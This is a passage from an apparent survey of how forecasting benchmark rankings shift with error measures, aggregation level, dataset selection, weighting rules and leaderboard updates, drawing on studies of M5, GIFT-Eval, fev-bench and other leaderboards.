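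The gap in mean MASE is 0.046 over 100 tasks, so a single task on which Toto-2 scored 4.6 worse would be enough to explain it. The arithmetic mean depends more on tasks where all the models have a high MASE. A user who cares about typical accuracy would probably prefer Toto-2, and one who cares about the hardest series would probably prefer TiRex-2.

### Forecasting the total or each customer

The level at which forecasts were evaluated made the biggest difference in Islam and Mohammed's study. When they forecast the total value of work on the marketplace, the production method came second out of 19, and no method was significantly better. When they forecast each customer separately, it came 23rd out of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

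Each method made new forecasts for the total, so this isn't strictly a rescoring. The two tests also differed in their methods, cut-offs and error measures. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated both with the same 19 methods and eight cut-offs. The production method ranked second on the total and 17th on individual customers.

The total also gives large customers more weight, which might have explained the result. But weighting each customer by its average monthly value, while keeping the customer forecasts, raised the production method only from 23rd to 20th. The level of aggregation therefore explains most of the change.

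Adding customers together cancels much of their random variation but keeps the patterns they share. Suppose each customer's monthly spending has a seasonal swing of 10 that all customers share, and independent random variation of 100. For 2,500 customers together, the seasonal swing is 25,000 and the random part is about 5,000, because independent variation grows only with the square root of the number of customers. A method that copies last year's value therefore copies mostly noise for a single customer, but mostly the seasonal pattern for the total. In the marketplace data, the total typically moves by 7 percent of its average level in a month, compared with 32 percent for the median customer.

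Islam and Mohammed also tested the levels in between. They grouped all 5,779 customers by size, added up the values in each group, and ranked the same 19 methods on the totals.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Place by median WAPE | Place by mean RMSSE | Place by mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
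| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Within any row, changing the statistic moves the production method by at most three places, while changing the level moves it by 12 to 14. Most of the drop in rank happens with the first split, into five groups of more than 1,000 customers each. When customers were assigned to groups at random, the drop was more gradual, with the production method in places 2, 6, 10, 15 and 16 by median WAPE.

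No method was found to beat the production method on the total, but the significance test used only 126 forecast errors there, compared with 66,068 for individual customers. With so few errors, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

To check whether the result was specific to their company, they ran the same procedure with seven simple methods on the M5 retail data, summed to months. The method that worked like the production method came first on total sales and last on individual products, where all six others beat it significantly. When they added five foundation models, it was second of 12 on total sales, behind FlowState, and still last on individual products.

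They then tried 304 monthly series of Australian tourism, which are smooth and seasonal. The method again came first on the national total and last on the individual series, but only one of the six other methods beat it significantly on the individual series. A random sample of 304 M5 series still showed three to six significant differences, so the smaller number of tourism series does not explain the weaker effect. The weaker effect is consistent with the explanation that random variation in the individual series cancels out in the total, because the tourism series have little random variation.

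The direction of the effect depends on which methods are compared. The pattern was reversed in the M5 competition itself, where the best entries, machine-learning models trained on the whole hierarchy, beat the simple benchmarks by a wide margin on the highest totals but by only a few percent on individual products. The level weights in a rule like M5's can therefore determine whether a method that is good on totals ranks above one that is good on products.

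The full comparison comes from one company, where both authors work. The data are private, so outsiders can't check the main ranking. Islam and Mohammed have published their code, and anyone can repeat the M5 result.

### A wrong divisor

The same study includes an accidental rescoring. For each customer, Field Nation's system averages the forecasts of the three methods that did best at earlier cut-offs. Islam and Mohammed tested whether this was better than always using the production method. Their first analysis found it much worse, with a test statistic that seemed overwhelming.

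The combined forecast's score was too high because its error had been divided by the seasonal naive's mean absolute error, which is never larger than the root mean squared error that should have been used. The scores it was compared with were correct.

If the seasonal naive forecast misses by 1 and 7, its mean absolute error is 4 and its root mean squared error is 5. A forecast with a root mean squared error of 4 should score 0.8, but dividing by the mean absolute error gives 1.0. Even for normally distributed errors, the root mean squared error is 25 percent larger than the mean absolute error, and the difference is greater for series with occasional spikes. With the correct divisor, the combined forecast had a mean RMSSE of 0.724 over 5,832 cases, compared with 0.946 for the production method. Inflating the combined forecast's score by 31 percent is enough to reverse that result.

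The wrong result looked plausible, so a quick check did not catch it. Such errors are most likely when researchers score an ensemble with their own code and take the other methods' scores from a library.

### Judging the rules themselves

Rescoring the same forecasts measures how much a ranking depends on the rule, but it can't show which rule is right, because the rescored results all come from the same errors and none provides an independent standard.

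Armstrong and Collopy faced this difficulty when they tested how well a small sample of series could recover the true order of the methods. As the true order, they used the ranking by median percentage error on the full set of series. Rankings from small samples by the geometric mean of ratios had an average correlation with that order of 0.85 on annual data and 0.41 on quarterly data. When they used the consensus of all six measures instead, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.50. The conclusions were similar, but both standards came from the measures they were testing.

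A simulation can provide an independent standard. Corani and colleagues generated their data and knew its true distribution, so they could tell that the mean rank had chosen the wrong model. The cost of errors can also serve as a standard when a company knows what it loses from a missed sale or an idle power plant. Bosse and colleagues suggest asking decision makers what they care about. If they care about several things, an analyst can add up scores on several scales with explicit weights.

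Agreement between rules doesn't prove that the top-ranked forecast is best, since several rules can share a weakness. On intermittent sales, for example, MAE, MASE and WAPE can all rank a forecast of zero first, but a shop that used it to order stock would never have the product to sell.

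## The same methods ranked on different datasets

Other researchers have scored the same methods by the same rule on different datasets. Their results help show whether a ranking from one collection of datasets would hold on another, which rescoring the same forecasts under a different rule can't show.

### Picking datasets to win

To test how much the choice of datasets can affect which methods look best, Roque and colleagues ranked 13 methods, including classical ones and recent neural networks, by sMAPE on subsets of commonly used datasets. By choosing four favorable datasets, an author could present six of the methods (46 percent) as the best and 10 (77 percent) as among the top three. With three datasets, these counts rise to seven (54 percent) and 12 (92 percent).

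These shares measure what a selective author could do and are not evidence that any author did it. They also don't show how many subsets favour each method. Ten datasets give 120 subsets of three and 210 subsets of four, and a method that wins on only one subset counts as much as a method that wins on half of them.

An author who picks datasets without looking at the results can still pick a subset on which the wrong method ranks first. Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts this risk by about 40 percent. The neural networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than the classical methods were. The study predates current foundation models, so its percentages may not apply to them.

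A single dataset can be enough to determine which method ranks first. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned five neural networks for long-horizon forecasting with the same search procedure on 14 datasets. The table gives the mean squared error of four of them, averaged over the datasets. The fifth, TimeMixer, sometimes failed to converge on one dataset, which made its average meaningless.

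| Model | All 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 |

On MotorImagery, a medical dataset, iTransformer's error was 1.69 and the next best model's was 3.65. Errors on most of the other datasets were below 1, so this one gap produced nearly all of iTransformer's lead in average error. The lead depends partly on the averaging rule, since iTransformer, TimeXer and PatchTST tie at 2.93 when compared by average rank over all 14 datasets.

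Brigato and colleagues also took six of the datasets, each with four horizons, and left out one horizon at a time. TimeXer came first in two of the four cases, and DLinear and iTransformer in one each. DLinear won by 6 percent, but the other three wins were by about 1 percent or less, so most of the changes in first place were between models that were practically tied.

How a benchmark counts similar datasets can also change the results. Long-horizon benchmarks often include four ETT datasets, which record two electricity transformers at two sampling frequencies. iTransformer's developers tested it on nine datasets, four of them ETT. According to Brigato and colleagues, iTransformer won 33.3 percent of the comparisons when every dataset and horizon counted separately, but 71.4 percent after its developers averaged over the horizons and merged the four ETT datasets into one. Either count is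 reasonable, but an author who decides after seeing the results can choose the more flattering one. An extended version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and again finds that slight changes to the setup can change the conclusions.

### Splitting the M5 data in half

Rankings can also change between datasets that nobody selected to favour a method. In their 2021 study of the M5 competition, Hewamalage and colleagues tested whether its ranking would hold on similar data. They had no second retailer, so they split the 30,490 individual product series at random into halves of 15,245 and added up each half into its own hierarchy. They ranked the competition's best methods on both halves and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They averaged this correlation over 76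 random splits and called the result "rank stability".

| Error measure | Top 5 methods | Top 50 methods |
|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE, the competition's measure | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE without revenue weights | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MAE weighted by revenue | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.88 |

If the top two of five methods swap places, the correlation is still 0.90, so a value of 0.29 means that the order of the top five changed a great deal from one half to the other.

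Most of the competition's 42,840 series have little weight in WRMSSE. The 12 levels of the hierarchy are weighted equally, so the 154 series in the top nine levels have three quarters of the total weight. The effective number of series for the whole competition is at most 68, and would be that high only if all series within each level had the same revenue. The series also overlap, since the upper levels are sums of the lower ones.

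The scaled measures in the table, such as MASE and WAPE, also give equal weight to each level here. When Hewamalage and colleagues averaged these measures over all series at once, without revenue weights, every correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00. But the ranking depended almost entirely on individual products, so it reflected little of how well the methods forecast total sales.

Methods also rank differently at different levels. Among the top 50 methods, WRMSSE had a stability of 0.93 on each of the three lowest levels and between 0.60 and 0.80 on the other nine. Its stability for all levels combined was 0.56, lower than on any single level. This fits Islam and Mohammed's finding that the production method on their marketplace was among the best on the total and among the worst on individual customers. When two such levels are averaged, a small change in either can reorder the methods.

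In a test that used only the top and bottom levels, Hewamalage and colleagues found that the total could have 5 percent of the weight with little loss of stability among the top 50 methods. At that weight, the total would still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product series.

Weighting by value lowers stability because it makes the score depend on fewer series. On individual products, MASE had a stability of 0.99 without revenue weights and 0.84 with them. For MASE and RMSSE, the weights can also magnify the effect of a bad divisor. Measures that take their divisor from the test period, such as WAPE, were more stable, though Hewamalage and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the M5 data. They conclude that weighting reduced the stability of every measure, but in their figures the stability of MAE fell from 0.74 to 0.60 for the top five methods and rose from 0.69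 to 0.77 for the top ten.

A stable ranking can still be a bad one. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. They also multiplied each method's forecasts by the constant that gave the lowest error in the test period. sMAPE had a stability of 1.00 on individual products, but the best constant there was zero for every method, so each method scored best by forecasting no sales at all.

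The rankings on the first 14 days of the test period and on the last 14 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.14 for WRMSSE and between −0.20 and 0.10 for the other measures. Some of the difference may come from the forecast horizon, because some methods may be better a few days ahead and others three weeks ahead. On individual products the correlation under WRMSSE was 0.74, so the instability again came mostly from the upper levels. The random halves cover the same 28 days, so their correlation of 0.29 probably overstates how well the ranking would hold at another time.

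Hewamalage and colleagues still expect broad conclusions from M5 to hold, such as the strong performance of methods based on decision trees, but their results undermine the exact order of the top entries.

### Results by horizon, frequency and difficulty

Splitting a collection by type of series shows which types raise or lower a method's average error. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, compared NHITS, a neural network, with six classical methods on 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series. NHITS had the lowest average sMAPE, but one step ahead it only matched Theta and ETS, two classical methods based on exponential smoothing. It beat Theta on only about half of the series.

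In *ModelRadar* (2025), the same three researchers compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. NHITS was again best overall, but not under every condition.

| Forecasts scored | Lowest average sMAPE |
|---|---|
| All | NHITS |
| Monthly series | NHITS, then TFT |
| Quarterly series | NHITS, then ETS |
| First step ahead | ETS and Theta |
| Last step of the horizon | NHITS |
| Stationary series | Theta |
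| Non-stationary series | NHITS |
| Hardest tenth of the series | Simple exponential smoothing |

TFT, a neural network, came second on monthly data but was third from last among the ten methods compared in detail on quarterly data.

Only some of these conditions help a user choose a method. A user knows the frequency and horizon before forecasting, and can test the past of a series for stationarity. But Cerqueira and colleagues define the hardest series by the seasonal naive's error in the test period, which nobody knows in advance. They also find that ETS and Theta do better than NHITS on anomalies, but they define anomalies as values outside the seasonal naive's 99 percent prediction interval, so a user cannot identify those in advance either. Scoring only unusual outcomes can also reward a method for forecasting them too often, just as a forecaster who predicts a storm every day would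 get a perfect score if only stormy days counted.

About 95 percent of the series in both studies come from M4, so the results mostly describe how the methods perform on different parts of M4 and don't show whether the same patterns appear in other collections.

*Severe but Harmless* (2026) tests whether rankings on traffic data change at weekends, outside peak hours or in other places. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. On two of the three datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, tau was at least 0.905 in every condition. On the third, LargeST-SD, it was 0.333 for weekends, so a third of the pairs swapped, and a simple historical average moved ahead of both foundation models. Resampling the days gave a range of 0.20 to 0.47, so the change is unlikely to come from a few odd days. Someone who chose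 a foundation model based on weekday traffic would have chosen badly for weekends on LargeST-SD, but not in most of the other cases.

### Choosing a model by the structure of a series

If the best method depends on the type of series, choosing by type should beat choosing by one overall ranking. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, using seven foundation models and four simple baselines on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. They defined eight structural features, including trend, overlapping seasonal patterns, intermittent demand and the effect of a covariate. For each feature, they copied real test windows and strengthened the feature in the copies.

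They then held out the datasets from one source at a time and used the rest to recommend three models for series with a particular feature. They compared three ways of choosing:

- the lowest MASE on all the original windows, as on an ordinary leaderboard
- the lowest MASE on windows with that feature strengthened
- the closest match between the change in a model's forecast and the actual change when the feature gets stronger

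A recommendation counted as a hit if its three models included the one with the lowest MASE on real held-out windows with that feature. Out of 211 recommendations, the overall ranking had 138 hits (65.4 percent), the feature-specific MASE had 140 (66.4 percent), and the match of the changes had 145 (68.7 percent). Picking three models at random would have hit less than a third of the time, so most of the useful information was already in the overall ranking.

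Zhang and colleagues call the improvements modest, and even "modest" may overstate them. Feature by feature, the best method gained 11 hits in total and lost four compared with the overall ranking. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The 211 cases also aren't independent, because a dataset can have several features. Results for single features are even less certain. For series that depend on other series, for example, feature-specific MASE had three hits out of nine, while the overall ranking had seven.

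The overall ranking is hard to beat partly because one model, Google's TimesFM 3.0, had the lowest error on at least five of the eight features in every group of tasks. If the same model is best for most types of series, choosing a model by type helps little. The horizon mattered more for Toto 2.0, whose average rank by feature-specific MASE worsened from 2.1 on GIFT-Eval's short horizons to 5.4 on its long ones.

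### Equal weights in fev-bench

The best evidence for a stable order comes from fev-bench, although Toto, TabPFN-TS and FlowState changed places there when the tasks were weighted differently. The benchmark has 26 datasets on energy and only five on nature, so when Shchur and colleagues gave every domain the same total weight, a task on nature counted about five times as much as one on energy. They also tried weighting six groups of sampling frequencies equally, which gave quarterly and yearly data together a sixth of the weight, although they supply only about eight of the 100 tasks.

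| Model | Win rate, equal tasks | Win rate, equal frequency groups | Win rate, equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 45.5% | 48.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 52.7% | 47.6% |

By win rate, the top four stay in the same order under all three weightings. Lower down, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt, which are half a point apart, swap places under both alternative weightings. The largest change is between TFT and the statistical ensemble, which trails TFT by 5.9 points when all tasks count equally but leads it by 7.2 when all frequency groups count equally. This is probably because TFT has to learn each task from scratch, and quarterly and yearly series give it little data to learn from.

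Changing the weights is a milder test than changing the datasets, since all 100 tasks still count. Shchur and colleagues also publish results for fev-bench-mini, a subset of 20 tasks chosen to represent the full benchmark. The top three by win rate are the same as on all 100 tasks. By skill score, however, TabPFN-TS moves from fourth place to second, with 47.6 percent against 44.0 percent for TimesFM-2.5. So even a subset designed to be representative can change the order near the top. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which compares ways of choosing such subsets in other fields of machine learning, warns that a method may appear to lead only because of the tasks selected.

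### Why some orders hold

The size of the gap between two methods matters most, and a simple calculation shows how it interacts with the number of datasets. Suppose the advantage of one method over another varies between datasets, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the datasets are independent and the variation is roughly normal, the better method comes out behind with probability

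$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

where $d$ is its true average advantage, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True advantage | 3 datasets | 6 datasets | 30 datasets | 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 43% | 40% | 29% | 16% |
| 5 points | 19% | 11% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 10 points | 4% | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

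When the advantage is 5 points, going from three datasets to six cuts the risk by about 43 percent, close to what Roque and colleagues measured for 13 methods. When the advantage is 1 point, the same increase cuts the risk by only 7 percent. Adding a few datasets therefore helps much less when the leading methods are nearly tied, as they often are on current benchmarks.

The calculation also assumes that the datasets are independent, but tasks from the same source are not. If the results on GIFT-Eval's eight Electricity tasks have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent tasks. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, find that a benchmark's resolution, the smallest difference it can reliably detect, depends on the number of independent sources, not the number of tasks. All of M5's series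 come from one retailer and one month of testing, which helps explain why its ranking could be so unstable despite the large number of series.

Methods of different kinds often differ by a wide margin, so their order is easier to establish on any one type of data, but it can reverse on another. The order reversed for TFT and the statistical ensemble, and for the historical average and the foundation models on weekend traffic. Methods of the same kind tend to do well and badly on the same datasets, so a change of data affects them similarly, but the gaps between them are often too small to measure. Someone with quarterly data who is choosing between TFT and a statistical ensemble should look at the results for quarterly data. But even all 100 tasks in fev-bench don't show a clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, and the quarterly tasks alone would be far fewer.

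## What public leaderboards show over time

Several forecasting leaderboards publish every method's score on every task and keep their old versions. Anyone can therefore reconstruct a past ranking, recalculate it with a different rule for combining errors, or check which methods changed rank when a new one was added.

### How GIFT-Eval's rule changed

GIFT-Eval has more entries than any other forecasting leaderboard. Salesforce counted 27 submissions when it announced Moirai 2.0 in 2025, and by mid-November 2026 there were 170 entries.

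GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from far fewer datasets. Aksu and colleagues count 23 in their paper, treating M4 as one dataset. Salesforce counts 28 in its announcement of the benchmark because it counts each of M4's six sampling frequencies separately.

Electricity, Solar and the two ETT transformer datasets supply eight tasks each, so each has eight times the weight of a dataset with one task, such as COVID deaths. These four datasets, out of 28, account for 32 tasks, a third of the benchmark and its entire energy domain. If every dataset had the same weight, the four would have 14 percent of the total.

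In 2024, Aksu and colleagues scored median forecasts by MAPE and forecast distributions by CRPS. They divided each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task and took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. They also reported a mean rank by CRPS to keep any single dataset from skewing the result.

PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, came first on all three summaries. But Crossformer, another network trained this way, had the best result on 16 tasks, compared with only ten for PatchTST. Auto-Theta, a classical method, had an average CRPS 41 percent worse than that of the seasonal naive method but a better mean rank (15.2 against 16.6).

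MAPE was a poor fit for this data. On one taxi dataset measured every 15 minutes, IBM's FlowState has a MASE of 0.55 but a MAPE of about 1.2 trillion, because some actual values are nearly zero. Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's MAPE gives a ratio of ordinary size, but a few time steps determine it.

Around November 2024, Aksu and colleagues changed how GIFT-Eval scores methods, replacing MAPE with MASE and the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. The new code still calculated each method's mean rank by CRPS, and the leaderboard listed methods in that order, so the order of two methods could still depend on which others were included. The code also breaks ties in favor of the method whose name comes first alphabetically, and it fills in a blank score with the average over all methods and tasks, however hard the task is.

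Among several other changes in the maintainers' 2025 log, Aksu and colleagues corrected the naive and seasonal naive scores on 24 July, and AutoETS and Timer each fell two places. Such a correction can't reorder the other methods under a geometric mean, but it can under a mean rank, because each method is also ranked against the two naive forecasts.

On 5 August, after independent groups asked for fairer comparisons, the maintainers added a column for test data leakage and a mean rank by MASE. The leaderboard has ranked models by that mean rank since then. Rankings from July 2025 and September 2025 therefore use different error measures, the first for forecast distributions and the second for single-number forecasts. Later that year the maintainers added a label for zero-shot models and a column showing whether the evaluation code is public.

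### How small a difference the data can detect

In November 2026, Sikder and Pillutla published a tool that calculates a leaderboard's resolution from its published scores. They define the resolution for two entries as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5 percent level would detect 80 percent of the time.

The gap between the two entries is the average difference between their ranks on the 97 tasks. The more that difference varies from task to task, the less reliable the gap is, and it varies a lot. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares 14 models on GIFT-Eval. Chronos-2, one of the strongest, has a median rank of third by MASE, but its rank on individual tasks ranges from first to last.

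Sikder and Pillutla estimate the standard error of the gap between two entries' mean ranks and multiply it by about three to get the resolution for that pair. The entries in fourth and fifth place, for example, have mean ranks 0.91 apart, with a standard error of 2.24. Their resolution is 6.7 places, more than seven times the gap.

They treat the dataset, not the task, as the independent unit. The differences between two top-ten entries on tasks from the same dataset have a correlation between 0 and 0.51, depending on the pair, with a median of 0.14. At 0.14, eight tasks from one dataset give about as much information as four independent tasks, and at 0.51 they give less than two independent tasks would.

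Treating correlated tasks as independent produces false discoveries. In simulations with correlated tasks and no true difference, a bootstrap that did this found a difference in 10 to 35 percent of cases, instead of the intended 5 percent. The researchers' own test had a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent when they resampled GIFT-Eval's real results.

The median gap between neighbours in GIFT-Eval's top ten is 0.91 rank places, while the median resolution, the smallest difference the data can detect, is 6.8. The whole top ten spans only 11 places, less than twice that resolution. Even the gap of 4.25 between first and second place is smaller than the resolution for that pair, which is 9.3. Sixth and seventh are 0.01 apart.

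The test finds a significant difference in only one of the nine neighbouring pairs, the entries in ninth and tenth place. Their gap is just 1.33, but the difference between them varies little from one dataset to another. It is no longer significant after correcting for the nine comparisons. To detect the median gap, GIFT-Eval would need about 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300.

Sikder and Pillutla ran the same analysis on five other leaderboards. TIME is the benchmark on which average error and average rank put Sundial, Moirai and VisionTS++ in opposite orders. Chronos Benchmark II is a set of 27 tasks from Amazon's Chronos project. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the typical gap between neighbouring models is too small to detect with the data.

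| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Tasks | Entries | Neighbouring pairs separated, out of nine | Resolution divided by median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 97 | 128 | 1 | 7.5 |
| fev-bench | 39 families | 100 | 40 | 0 | 3.6 |
| fev-bench-mini | 15 families | 20 | 40 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 sources | 27 | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 98 | 43 | 0 | 11 |
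| BOOM | 2,554 series | 6,750 | 23 | 9 | 0.63 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 groups | 6,750 | 23 | 5 | 2.04 |

BOOM is the exception because it has 2,554 series. Neighbouring models are closer together on BOOM than on GIFT-Eval, with a median gap of 0.31 places, but BOOM's resolution is 0.20. That resolution is calculated as if every series were independent. The series all describe software systems, and those in the same domain may well share patterns. When Sikder and Pillutla group the series into 23 domains, one of which holds 44 percent of the rows, the test separates only five of the nine pairs. The right figure is probably between these two results. BOOM also covers only one kind of data, so its precision is of little help in choosing a model for retail sales.

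Under the geometric mean, GIFT-Eval's resolution is about 5 percent, and the median gap between neighbouring models is about half a percent. Meyer and colleagues report that their model t0-beta ranks third on GIFT-Eval among zero-shot foundation models, within 4 percent of the best, so the benchmark may be unable to separate it from the leader.

According to geoalgo's *Analysing the trend over time of GiftEval time series benchmark*, MASE on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard has improved by about 0.07 a year on average. A 5 percent difference at t0-beta's MASE of 0.69 is 0.034, or roughly half a year of progress, which GIFT-Eval can detect.

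### Reversals between unchanged entries

When two entries are this close, a third entry can decide their order under a pool-dependent rule. To find out how often this has happened, Sikder and Pillutla replayed the version histories of four leaderboards, skipping updates that changed the set of tasks. At each remaining update, they counted the pairs that swapped places among entries that were already in the top ten and whose own files had not changed.

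| Leaderboard and rule | Updates replayed | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, mean rank by MASE | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench, win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II, mean rank | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME, mean rank by MASE | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 226 | 31 | 43 |

About one update in seven reversed the order of at least one pair of entries. No pair changed order under geometric means or skill scores over the same updates, since an entry's score under either method doesn't depend on the other entries.

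Seventeen of the 43 reversals did not affect a main ranking at the time. TIME's 13 reversals occurred in a secondary column because TIME sorts by a geometric mean. Four of GIFT-Eval's 20 reversals date from before 5 August 2025, while the leaderboard still sorted by CRPS.

ChakraTS lost second place on fev-bench to Google's TimesFM-3 in October 2026, although neither developer had submitted anything new. On 13 October, ChakraTS had a win rate of 85.39 percent and TimesFM-3 had 85.26 percent. A model called timeh2o-v1-tiny then joined, and the next day ChakraTS had 84.66 percent and TimesFM-3 had 84.91 percent.

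The next update reversed the order of TiRex-2 and the largest Toto 2.0 model, in eighth and ninth place. The new entry was a system from *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent writes and revises a forecasting program around a frozen foundation model. *TimeRSI* reports that the system beat all 31 published submissions on fev-bench. Its addition lowered most models' win rates, but Toto won more of its comparisons with the new system than TiRex-2 did, which was enough to put Toto ahead.

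On GIFT-Eval, three unrelated organisations submitted entries in the week to 7 September 2026. The mean ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, reversing their order.

Adding several sizes of one model to a leaderboard can have the same effect as adding several rival models. On 30 April 2026, Toto 2.0 joined GIFT-Eval in five sizes, and an unchanged entry, Migas-1.0, fell from seventh to tenth. Two of the entries that passed it, Synapse and ZooCast-Top1, were also unchanged.

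Sikder and Pillutla also tested how easily someone could cause such changes. They added a near-copy of one entry at a time to GIFT-Eval, with every error multiplied by 1.000001. The top ten changed order in 42 of 128 cases on GIFT-Eval and in 8 of 40 on fev-bench. A developer could therefore shift rivals' places by submitting a trivial variant of an existing model, although there is no evidence in the records that anyone has done this on purpose.

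The reversals are small and mostly involve pairs of models that the data couldn't separate anyway, so users lose nothing by treating those pairs as tied. The reversals matter more to developers who advertise an exact place. A model's score on fixed data is permanent, but its place under a mean rank can change whenever anyone submits. This contradicts the argument in *LiveHouse-TS* that a model at the top of a static benchmark stays there indefinitely because its rank is permanent once computed.

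### Which entries share the lead

Sikder and Pillutla propose reporting a leading group instead of a single winner. The group contains the top-ranked entry and every entry that the test can't distinguish from it.

Under GIFT-Eval's mean rank by MASE, the group consists of STRIDE w/ Synapse, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and LS-MoE. The older mean rank by CRPS gives the same three. Under the geometric mean, the group has 17 members and EXAONE-Forecast-Agent comes first.

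The difference affects what a user should choose. The top ten entries on GIFT-Eval are all agentic pipelines, which select or combine several models' forecasts for each series. Nine declare no reproduction code, so a company that takes the ranking literally would probably choose a system it can't rebuild. The group of 17 also includes TimesFM-3, a pretrained model whose weights Google has released. For most users it is easier to run, and the geometric mean gives no clear evidence that it is worse than the leader.

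Two entries may still differ in accuracy when the test doesn't separate them. TimesFM-3's errors could be a few percent larger than the leader's without the test detecting the difference. The leading group would be larger with fewer datasets, and with only three it might include most of the leaderboard.

When Sikder and Pillutla resampled real results, their usual test gave false alarms about 16 percent of the time under the geometric mean, compared with 5 percent under the mean rank. They trace this to single datasets with very large differences. In 28 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, one dataset supplies more than half of the variance in the comparison, most often Solar, which has eight tasks.

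They therefore tried other tests and kept one with an acceptable false-alarm rate, which ranks the average differences on the 28 datasets. It gives a leading group of 16, so the larger group doesn't depend on the faulty test. However, this test counts each dataset once, while the leaderboard's geometric mean counts each task once.

A leaderboard therefore has to choose between mean rank, which depends on the other entries, and the geometric mean, which depends heavily on a few datasets. The choice can move an entry a long way, as with one that is 43rd by mean rank and seventh by geometric mean. Sikder and Pillutla recommend reporting the geometric mean along with the largest share of the variance that comes from any one source. That seems the better option, since users can check whether a dominant dataset resembles their own data, while a new entry's effect on the ranking has nothing to do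 with anyone's forecasts.

Filtering GIFT-Eval's leaderboard by horizon, sampling frequency or domain doesn't make the order more reliable. Sikder and Pillutla checked the ten filtered tabs that draw on at least six sources. A different entry leads in three of them, but no neighbouring pair in any tab's top ten is reliably separated.

### How much history a model receives

A leaderboard's results files contain scores but not the settings that produced them, such as how many past values a model receives before it forecasts. In the first GIFT-Eval experiments, Aksu and colleagues gave TimesFM 512 steps and VisionTS 2,000, and they searched for the best length between 1,000 and 8,000 for Moirai. They cut the series to 1,000 steps for the classical methods to save time. These choices are reasonable, since models differ in how much history they can use.

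To measure the effect, Sikder and Pillutla ran four open models twice on the 70 GIFT-Eval tasks with long enough series. The first run used each model's history length from the benchmark's example code, and the second used only the last 512 steps. The table shows how much the geometric mean of the MASE ratios rose in the second run.

| Model | Documented history, in steps | Increase in error at 512 steps | 95 percent interval |
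|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | up to 15,360 | 15.3% | 4.1% to 32.6% |
| Toto 1.0 | up to 4,096 | 15.3% | 4.0% to 27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | 6.2% | 1.6% to 10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | 2.7% | −0.9% to 6.2% |

The errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto rose on 64 of the 70 tasks. On the same tasks, the best and worst entries in the top ten differ by 11.8 percent. The intervals are wide, so the experiment doesn't establish that the increase in error is larger than that difference, but the increase is large compared with the gaps between neighbouring entries. Two newer models, TimesFM-3 and Timestral, lost even more accuracy, about 30 percent, on a smaller set of 12 tasks.

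The experiment shows how far apart two honest evaluations of the same model could be, but it doesn't show that any leaderboard entry used too short a history. The stated history length can also be misleading, because a dataset may contain less history than that. On the US births data, for example, models with documented lengths from 2,048 to 15,360 steps received only 983.

Sikder and Pillutla identify sampling as a second unrecorded setting. Toto forecasts by drawing random samples of the future. When they had it return one forecast per series, its error on the 12 tasks was 5.5 percent higher than on the leaderboard. Using the median of 256 samples reproduced the published results almost exactly. They recommend that leaderboards record both settings, as well as the test windows, the scaling of the inputs and the rule for combining scores.

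### Shared data and dated snapshots

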